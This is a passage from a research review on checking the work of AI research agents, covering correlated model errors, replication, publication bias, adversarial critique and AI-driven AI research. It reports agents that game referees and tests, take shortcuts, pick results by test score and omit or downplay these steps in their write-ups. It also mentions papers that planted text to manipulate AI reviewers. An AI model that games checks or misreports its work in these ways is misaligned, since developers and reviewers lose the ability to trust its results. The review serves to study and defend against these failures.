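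|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though some of these items may be ambiguous, since the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members, so correlated judges can still be worth combining.

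Choosing a model from another family has a limited advantage. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models from different families were no less correlated than models from the same family on cases they should have rejected, and this result held after adjustment for ability and subject.

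What matters for replication is how often both models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between these errors, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A more accurate replicator can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the original model's.

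*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much the same in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

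The same researchers propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found 30 to 78% of the models' shared errors this way. The method misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these are the errors most likely to survive replication.

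All these studies measured judgements about fixed questions. A replicating agent also runs an experiment, and new data can contradict a belief that every model shares. Errors in replications may therefore be less correlated than in these studies. But if two agents clean their data in the same way or misunderstand the same method, they will still make the same errors in new experiments. Nobody has measured this correlation for research agents in open-ended work, so the 50% in the earlier calculation is only an illustration.

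### Training an agent to replicate papers

Agents can already repeat parts of published studies. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, which contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent received a paper with one results figure removed. It had one hour, and one-seventh of a graphics processor, to run the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and draw the figure. They then trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of 68 tasks that it had not trained on, all from papers on scientific applications.

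Some of the other agents' attempts took shortcuts that would have appeared to replicate the original claim whether or not it was true. One paper described an agent that learns skills in a game and reuses them on new tasks. The best Claude run supplied a ready-made library of skills, including those that solved the test tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over. In another task, a GPT-5.5 run steered a neural network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved version that showed it.

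Faraday took fewer such shortcuts in the examples the researchers examined, but they chose ones where its lead was largest. Its training also doesn't directly teach it to detect false claims. A judge, also based on GPT-5.5, scored each attempt on five qualities, including how closely the new figure matched the original and how well the result supported the paper's claim. An agent that correctly refuted a paper could lose points on both. A better test would include papers whose claims are known to be false and give credit for rejecting them.

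The scores are uncertain. The judge's rankings correlated only 0.19 with those of human experts, although the experts also agreed with one another only moderately (0.30), and the researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. The same model both wrote and judged Faraday's code, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

Falck and colleagues warn that Faraday's failures to replicate results do not discredit the original papers, since several of those results are ones they believe are sound. Suppose a replicator detects only 40% of true effects but wrongly supports only 5% of false claims. A failure would lower confidence in the earlier claim from 64% to 53%, while a success would raise it to 93%. A weak replicator can therefore provide strong evidence for a claim but little evidence against it, as long as its successes are independent.

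That condition may not hold for famous papers. An agent whose training data included the published result may aim for it, even with the figure removed. Every agent scored worse on more recent papers, and Falck and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data contained more about the older ones. Newer papers also tend to need more computing power to replicate.

### When negative results disappear

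A failed replication corrects an error only if someone records it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim repeatedly until it either accepts the claim as fact or rejects it. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but see only the published results and do not realise that some are missing. If experiments detect 80% of true effects and wrongly support 5% of false claims, each published success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each published failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

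Suppose the community publishes every positive result but only a fraction $f$ of the negative ones. The share of published tests that support a false claim is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95f}.$$

If $f$ is 5%, this share is 51%, although only one experiment in twenty supported the claim. A positive result moves the odds more than a negative one, so each new publication on average makes readers more confident in the false claim. This happens whenever the community publishes less than about 9% of its negative results. Below that level, demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help, because the extra evidence is biased in the same way. Real publication rates can come close to this level. In one review of antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite, 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, while only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative and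 another 5 were published as positive.

The same thing can happen inside a single agent's memory. An agent that stores every success but few failures will become more confident in a false method the longer it tests that method. This is easier to prevent in an agent than in a scientific community, because software can log every experiment automatically. Even if the agent cannot read the whole log, it can look up how many tests it ran and correct for those missing from its memory.

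*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) presents a model in which publishing every negative result is not the best policy. Most new ideas are false, so failing to confirm one adds little information, and publishing every such failure draws replication effort away from promising claims. A failure to replicate a published claim usually matters much more. In Nissen's model too, false claims gain acceptance much less often if negative results become easier to publish as belief in a claim grows. Both models therefore support reporting failures to replicate widely believed claims.

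McElreath and Smaldino acknowledge that they leave out the effort researchers waste repeating one another's unpublished failures. Avoiding that waste is a good reason for a research agent to record first failures too, as long as it doesn't use its replication budget on them.

How much replication a claim needs depends mainly on how plausible it was before testing and how often the tests give false positives. McElreath and Smaldino find that, with the values from the earlier example, most hypotheses with one successful replication are true. In a pessimistic case, one new hypothesis in a thousand is true, experiments support 60% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, and many results go unpublished. Published successes must then outnumber published failures by at least five before a hypothesis is more likely true than false. Concentrating replications on promising claims confirms more of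 the true ones, but it barely changes how likely a claim with a given record of successes and failures is to be true.

### Paying for checks

The value of a replication depends on what the agent will do with the claim. Suppose the agent drops any claim that fails one replication, and that dropping a true claim does as much harm as keeping a false one. Of 100 claims with one positive result, 64 are true and 36 false. With independent replications, the agent will drop about 34 of the false claims and 13 of the true ones, so it makes 21 fewer wrong decisions than if it kept every claim. Replication is then worthwhile if preventing one wrong decision is worth at least five replications. If the replicator has a 50% chance of repeating the cause of a false positive, the agent will drop only 17 false claims and still drop 13 true ones. Preventing one wrong decision would then have to be worth about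 23 replications. An agent should therefore prioritize claims that many later projects will rely on, such as a new way of cleaning data.

The simplest checks are quick. Reviews in Fujimura's system, including reruns, took 20 to 73 minutes for studies that had taken the research agent 6.5 to 12 hours. Rebuilding a pipeline or collecting new laboratory data can require as many resources as the original study or more, and the checks that expose the most serious errors are often among the more resource-intensive ones.

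People are already struggling to check all the work that research agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced more drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in several months. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Machine-checked proofs can reduce some of this work in mathematics, but most experimental claims have no equivalent.

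Agents will also neglect replication if their designers reward only new findings. Asaria and colleagues reserve a role for "skeptic" agents, which compete for computing time to replicate or refute other agents' results and never exchange messages with the agents they check. The system grants computing time for proposals before the results are known, so a lab does not lose its funding because of a negative result. A negative result may still affect the lab's reputation, since the researchers have not decided whether to count a well-run study with a negative result as a success.

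*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a journal system in which the operators of research agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. The system would also reward replication and draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer would record a judgement before seeing the others'. Törnberg warns that credits could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and the proposal still needs experimental tests.

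In this system, the publication record would show whether a paper's claims still stood, and it would link each correction to later work that relied on the disputed result. A self-improving agent could keep its memory the same way. If a replication failed, the agent could find every stored lesson that depended on the original result, including lessons it had drawn several projects later.

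## Adversarial critique

Adversarial critique is review by an agent or person whose task is to find what is wrong with a claim. It differs from replication, which produces new evidence, and from self-refinement, in which an author revises its own work. For example, when the agent that drops incomplete records from its test data refines its report, it may describe the cleaning step more clearly. Another agent that repeats the study from that description, without knowing where the error might lie, will probably find the same false gain. A critic asks which records are missing and whether the gain would remain if the agent put them back. Answering may require a new experiment, so critics often tell replicators what to change.

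The philosopher Karl Popper saw the purpose of criticism as eliminating false theories rather than improving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. The difference matters because an author can word a false claim more carefully or answer the obvious objections without making it true.

### Severe tests

Popper argued that almost any theory can find confirmations if its supporters look for them. In the list of his conclusions in Conversational Leadership's *Science as Falsification*, a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we did not know the theory. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, turns this into a requirement on tests. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have found flaws in the claim, had there been any.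 *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the formal version, in which a hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test with data $x_0$ if

1. $x_0$ agrees with $H$, and
2. if $H$ were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with $H$ less well.

Research agents often meet the first condition and neglect the second. Suppose the agent accepts the useless cleaning step if its average gain over 25 experiments exceeds 2 points. With the earlier figures, a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 3 points, the step passes 84% of the time. Including the incomplete records in the test data removes the bias and lowers the pass rate to 2.3%, which makes the test severe with the same number of experiments.

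An agent that tries many analyses and reports the best one also fails to test its claim severely, even if that analysis would have been sound on its own. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) points out that data dredging and cherry-picking often lead researchers to infer effects that don't exist.

One of Mayo's examples is a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit a cancer patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. To check the model, its developers had removed over half the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer center, kept the training and test data separate, the model predicted no better than chance. One of the developers dismissed their finding because they had not used his faulty method.

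Mayo also separates how well scientists have tested a claim from how probable they think it is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they came to regard it as well tested, around 2012. For each lesson, a research agent could store its confidence in the lesson and a record of the tests that could have refuted it. A critic could then find lessons that the agent trusts but has barely tested.

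Severity is an incomplete theory of evidence. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the tester adjusts the threshold for a severe test to the sample size. But this problem concerns large samples, and the useless cleaning step passes its weak test at any sample size.

Popper and Mayo explain what a good test is, and Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, explains why researchers need other people to design one. Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, such as the assumption that an instrument works as expected. Researchers usually take these assumptions for granted, and criticism makes them visible. Longino names four conditions for effective criticism: places where critics can raise objections, a community that responds to them, shared public standards, and a "tempered equality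 of intellectual authority", which roughly means that status doesn't settle arguments. The Duke case did not meet the second condition. Medical journals were reluctant to publish the critique, and the trials closed only after someone discovered that one developer had exaggerated the honors on his CV.

### Why self-refinement falls short

Earlier studies summarized in *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often approved the flawed premises they had started from. Part of the problem is that a model can produce a correct answer without recognizing that it is correct. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 problems from a mathematics competition. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but when the model had to choose among its own answers,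 it chose correctly on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash's achieved 43%.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tested whether separate stages of criticism would do better. In its pipelines, agents propose a scientific claim, criticize it and try to falsify it before giving a verdict, which may be "Uncertain". The researchers ran five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, on three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, interpreting synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether an idea was new. They measured the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

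Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate in all the models. A plausible explanation is that each revision adds another argument for the claim but no new evidence. The full pipeline also failed, but in opposite ways for different models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "Uncertain" so often that the rate was undefined in many conditions. GPT-5.4 labeled nearly every claim valid, and its false discovery rate was 75%.

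A small example shows why the rate can be undefined. Suppose three critics judge 100 claims, of which 25 are true.

| Critic | True, accepted | True, not accepted | False, accepted | False, not accepted | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75/100 = 75% |
| Accepts some | 15 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 5/20 = 25% |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0/0, undefined |

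The third critic makes no false discoveries because it accepts no claims, so counting its rate as zero would make it look like the best of the three. As the first row illustrates, a critic that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives. GPT-5.4 accepts nearly everything, so its 75% rate suggests that it did almost no filtering and that about three-quarters of the claims were false.

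A critic can be right to abstain when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) objects that most evaluations of scientific reasoning assume a model must always decide, even in these cases. If a self-improving agent records undecided claims as failures, a cautious critic will make it give up on good directions. The agent will lose far fewer of them if it instead records which test would settle each claim.

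*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases, because they depend on the model. This is a good reason to test each critic on claims already known to be true or false before relying on it. There is less reason to abandon critique, because these pipelines mainly gave verdicts on fixed tasks, whereas critics in a working laboratory can ask for records and further experiments.

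### What the paper leaves out

A critic can't find a fault that the report leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four such faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and picking results by their test scores. They invented a task that the models could not have seen in training. The systems had to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", that accepts or rejects strings of colored shapes. Each experiment varied one thing.

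To test how agents choose benchmarks, the researchers asked each agent to pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and increasing difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

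To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a system that had not seen the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a sample or with its own data, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers sometimes did not mention the substitution.

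*Choice of metric.* The systems could use two equally valid metrics, and the researchers corrupted the test data so that one metric would give worse scores. Neither system systematically chose the one with better scores. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first. When that was the shape-based metric, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs.

*Selection by test score.* This experiment gave the clearest evidence of bias. The researchers took five finished projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the project with the best training and validation results in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the one with the worst. After the swap, it chose the best in 31.5% of trials and the worst in 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted less,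 from 78.5% to 43.5% for the best and from 1% to 10% for the worst. Both systems therefore used the test set to decide what to report, which exposes them to the winner's curse. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflated their published results.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the faults. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

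| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

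With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as guessing at random. With the records, it caught 78.3% of the faults but also raised many false alarms. If one project in ten has a given fault, only about 22% of the reviewer's warnings based on the records would be correct, compared with about 10% of those based on the paper alone. The records-based warnings are still useful to someone who can check each one.

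The reviewer also had help that a real critic might lack, because its instructions described the fault it was looking for and the researchers had planted some of the leakage and metric faults by hand. Both research systems and the reviewer are now old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but later work supports the general point. Fujimura's reviewer, for example, needed the plans and control results to catch an unsupported claim.

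### An audit that prevented a false record

A critic can also work before the research starts, when correcting a mistake is easiest. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that can choose an open problem, write a program to score solutions, and then search for a better solution. Before the search, another agent checks that the problem is still open and that the stated record is current, and tries to construct invalid solutions that the scoring program would accept. A program that the agents cannot change runs these attempts. After the search, a further agent checks the best solution with its own code, without seeing the original scoring program.

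In its first fully autonomous run, the agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes. The aim is to find the largest set of 16-bit strings in which no two can become identical when each loses two bits. The agent cited a 2026 paper with a record of 215 strings. The auditor found codes of 216 to 223 strings on a public leaderboard, downloaded the largest, confirmed it was valid and rejected the task. The agent corrected the record to 223, searched for a larger code, found none and reported a tie. Ganesan notes that without the audit, the agent could have rediscovered a public code and announced a new record. The first audit cost $1.32 of the run's $9.86 total.

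Replication would not have caught this error, because the code with 223 strings is valid and only the claim that it was new would have been false.

### Separating proposing from judging

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics project that used critics throughout. The team's laboratory studies defects in diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. Agents built on GPT-5.6 proposed research questions, and a "principal investigator" built on GPT-6 judged them. Other agents checked the mathematics, ran the instruments (Claude Fable 5) and managed the project (Claude Opus 5).

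Over about 30 hours, the investigator rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. The proposers kept returning to the same few ideas, which made up 52 of 56 earlier proposals. The manager then put these ideas on an exclusion list, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. But the investigator finally accepted a revision of a question it had rejected. The revised question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response to any sequence of up to $L$ pulses. The investigator proved that the answer is $L^2+1$, provided each spin's errors stay constant during the sequence.

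The agents' first experiment would have been a poor test of this law. It used a full grid of nine three-pulse measurements to predict four others, and ordinary interpolation from the grid would have made the same predictions. The investigator rejected the design for that reason, which is close to Mayo's second condition. The new design used five three-pulse measurements and five shorter ones. With this design, the law predicted a definite difference among the four withheld responses, while two interpolation methods predicted no difference.

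The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria that the investigator set in advance, but it failed two control checks. The signal had drifted by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The investigator classified the run as inconclusive. The agents changed the measurement procedure, kept the criteria and reran the experiment for six hours. This run passed the control checks, and the measured difference was 40.0 ± 0.4 units, compared with a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

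An agent that looked for problems only in disappointing results would have accepted the first run. The case illustrates symmetric scrutiny well, but it is one project with no comparison group. The roles were also less separate than they look. The investigator that judged the experiments had also derived the law, and the reviewers of the final manuscript saw neither the code nor the raw data. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that those reviewers were poorly placed to find a hidden fault.

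### Assumptions that critics share with authors

If a critic makes the same mistakes as the author, its approval adds little. The studies of correlated errors found that different language models often make the same mistakes, and *Beyond Self-Critique* describes debates between copies of one model as "self-critique with theatrics". Longino warns that an assumption shared by everyone in a community is shielded from criticism, and may even grow stronger because it has survived a process that catches other errors. A critic's approval could reinforce a self-improving agent's bias in the same way.

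Ganesan's second autonomous run shows how this happens. The task was to beat the 180-comparison record for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The agent that wrote the task accidentally reversed the scoring range, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455 and a network with 179 would have scored 0.364. The calibration step checked individual values but not whether better solutions scored higher. The auditor read the range as intended, and the agent that wrote the report noticed that two numbers disagreed but did not find out why. The search found no valid network with 179 comparisons. If it had, the system would have treated the new record as a step backwards and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on an earlier task.

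Longino's remedy is criticism from outside the community, which Baggerly and Coombes provided in the Duke case and X-ray physicists provided for Millikan's electron charge. Designers can get part of the benefit by giving critics different information. An auditor would have found the reversal by computing the expected score of a 179-comparison network from the problem statement alone and then running the scoring program. A second model reading the same scoring rule might have missed it. Even outside critics can only test the assumptions they think of, so the confidence an agent gains from passing a review should depend on which faults the reviewer could have found.

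### Persuasive writing

A critic that reads a report may reward good writing instead of good evidence. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where three language models reviewed 253 papers written mainly by AI. With the same instructions and a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Human experts scored the 79 papers with the highest average AI scores. Their scores differed from GPT-5's by 0.91 points on average, from Claude's by 1.09 and from Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the positive results were cherry-picked. Two submitted papers contained text intended to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organizers' software detected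 both.

The reviewers were still useful when the paper itself contained evidence of a fault. One noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table, and all three noticed that another paper's abstract did not match its contents. It is much harder to notice that an experiment never took place or that the author left one out.

Designers can make style matter less by requiring critics to test their objections. In *CriticAL* (2024), a language model must write each objection to a scientific model as a short program. The program calculates a property of the data that might violate the scientific model's assumptions, and the system checks whether the discrepancy is large enough to matter. A person or another agent can then inspect and rerun the program. Requiring a test also protects authors from impressive but empty objections.

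Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, go further with a system called POPPER, whose agents design and run experiments that could falsify a hypothesis. But running an experiment doesn't guarantee a severe test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites one of POPPER's false positives, in which an agent could take a statistical association in one type of white blood cell as evidence of gene regulation that doesn't exist. The paper proposes that no result produced with an agent's help should count as complete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. It would let the same agent make that attempt, since agents have made such attempts much easier. That could work for checks with a clear outcome, but an agent that chooses its own checks may choose ones it expects to pass.

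### Authors that learn to satisfy their critics

An agent that learns from reviews may learn to pass them without doing better research. Faulty work can also pass by luck if it is resubmitted enough times. Suppose a critic detects a fault 78.3% of the time, as Luo and colleagues' reviewer did with full records, and an author submits the same faulty work five times, changing only the wording. If the critic's errors are independent, the chance that at least one submission passes is $1-0.783^5$, or about 71%. The chance could be higher for an author that learns from the critic's objections.

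Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round. Two cases came from a search for planets in data from TESS, a space telescope that records small dips in starlight. A program acted as referee, and the next agent received its verdict on each claim. The first version accepted supposed planets that dimmed their stars by 500 to 1,200%, although nothing can block more than 100% of a star's light. Ganesan added physical limits. An agent then noticed that the new referee gave unlimited credit for dips seen only once or twice, wrote this down in its notebook and submitted 279 of them. The referee now requires at least three dips.

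These failures were easy to see once Ganesan looked, and in two of the four incidents the agents had described the loophole in their own reports. That is another reason to give critics the full records. But if critics penalize such admissions, agents could learn to leave them out.

Ganesan found that better instructions did not solve the problem, but that it worked to judge the agents partly on data they could not see and to test the referee on cases with known answers. The final referee accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates and 30 of 49 known planets in another set of images, and it accepted none of 80 fake signals. It therefore misses between a fifth and two-fifths of real signals, and its true rate of accepting such fakes could be as high as about 4%. These rates are much more informative to a user than the false discovery rate alone.

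Hiding information from the author conflicts with one of Longino's conditions, because a community can respond only to criticism it hears. Designers can use two critics. One explains its objections in detail so that the author can address them, and the other accepts or rejects the result without explanation. The second critic will stay useful longer if it sees every earlier submission, since it can then tell whether the author fixed a fault or only removed the sentence that revealed it.

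## When AI systems do research on AI

An agent that studies AI can make errors that change itself or its successor, whereas misreading a physics experiment leaves the agent unchanged. If the agent wrongly concludes that a training method works, a developer may use the method to train the next model, and that model may run the next round of experiments.

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In EvoScientist, the improver updates the agent's memories but stays the same from one project to the next. When agents do AI research, the changes can also reach a model's weights, the tools that later agents will use, the evaluator or the improver itself. A person can read and delete a false note in an agent's memory, but a false belief in a model's weights is much harder to find.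 An error in the evaluator is worse still, because the evaluator is supposed to catch the other errors.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026). Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, a published safety report, that Sol sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that the 81-page card does not mention Sol's part in training Luna. There is no evidence that Luna inherited a fault, but a reviewer who relied on the card would not have known to check for one.

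### One error through three generations

Suppose a laboratory uses an honesty test to choose between two training methods. A judge model marks each answer as honest or dishonest, but it tends to mark a lie as honest if the lie comes with a caveat, such as "I may be wrong". Method A trains a model to say what it believes, while method B mostly trains it to add caveats. Models trained with method A are honest in 80% of their answers, and the judge marks 85% as honest. For method B, the figures are 70% and 90%. The agent that runs the comparison does the arithmetic correctly and recommends B, even though A produces more honest models.

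The laboratory trains a second model with method B. Because this model is more capable, it becomes the judge in the next honesty test, where it passes even more lies that contain caveats than the old judge did. It also reports some of the human-marked answers that the laboratory uses to calibrate the test as labelling mistakes, because it disagrees with them, and removes them.

The third model trains on answers that the second model approved. The recorded honesty score has risen each time, and the examples that could have exposed the error are no longer in the test.

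| Generation | What now carries the error | Outside check that could stop it | What the laboratory must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The honesty test | People mark answers from both methods without seeing the judge's verdicts | One comparison |
| Second | Also the second model and the new judge | People write lies with and without caveats, and see which ones the judge passes | The comparison, the second model's training and any research it has judged |
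| Third | Also the training data and the calibration examples | People test the third model's judgements on the original examples, stored where no agent can edit them | The training of both models and any research they have judged |

The earliest check takes the least work. People would need to mark about 300 answers from each method, enough for the true difference of 10 points to be nearly three standard errors.

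Whether such an error grows depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Let $e_g$ be the number of points by which the test overrates the model in generation $g$. Suppose the next generation multiplies this error by $\lambda$ and adds $u$ points of its own, and an outside check then removes a share $c$ of the total:

$$e_{g+1}=(1-c)(\lambda e_g+u).$$

With $\lambda=1.2$ and $u=2$, an error of 20 points grows to 26 after one generation and 33 after two if nobody checks. If a check removes 30% of the error in each generation, the error falls towards 8.75 points, and if it removes half, towards 2.5. Even a check that misses most of the error can stop it growing without limit, as long as it removes more than $1-1/\lambda$ of it in each generation, which here is a sixth. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the error levels off even without a check. These values are invented, and it would be hard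 to measure real ones without training several generations of models. The share $c$ that the check removes could fall over time if more capable models produce lies that people find harder to recognise.

### When behaviour changes but beliefs do not

An agent can become less safe as it improves, even if it acquires no false beliefs. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025; published at the ICLR conference in 2026) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

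Some of the models had trained on their own output, for instance by inventing coding problems and learning to solve them, and all of these handled harmful requests less safely afterwards. When the researchers tracked two models over 200 steps of such training, safety declined gradually. This can happen even when the self-made data contain nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so it is unclear how much of the decline occurred because the models wrote the data themselves.

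Memories had a similar effect on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarised its strategies. Adding these summaries to its prompt lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no memory, it doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long piece of coding advice would have had the same effect.

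The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began using refunds to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though the researchers measured it with only ten test queries every ten rounds.

This agent's belief about refunds was probably true, because customers do like them, and a replication would have confirmed it. Its fault was pursuing ratings at its employer's expense. The agent that drops incomplete records, by contrast, may have the same goals as its users but is wrong about what works. Replication and critique can expose such a false belief, but someone has to repeat the safety tests after each update to find a change in behaviour. A developer who tests a model once and assumes that the result still holds after months of accumulated memories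 may be wrong about the model's safety.

Selection for performance alone can produce such a change. Shao and colleagues had a program search for the arrangement of model calls that did best on coding tasks. It settled on making three independent attempts and then picking one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although this arrangement looks harmless. The picking step could favour the most detailed answer, which does more harm than a vague one when the request is harmful. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

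### How much AI research agents can do

An error could pass through many generations unnoticed only if agents did most of the research themselves, and they are not yet good at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to develop a new post-training technique. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

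On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only gains within the task's scope, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. The transcripts indicate that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from earlier work. A developer who accepted these reports without checking would have trained the next model with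 a nearly useless method and recorded it as progress.

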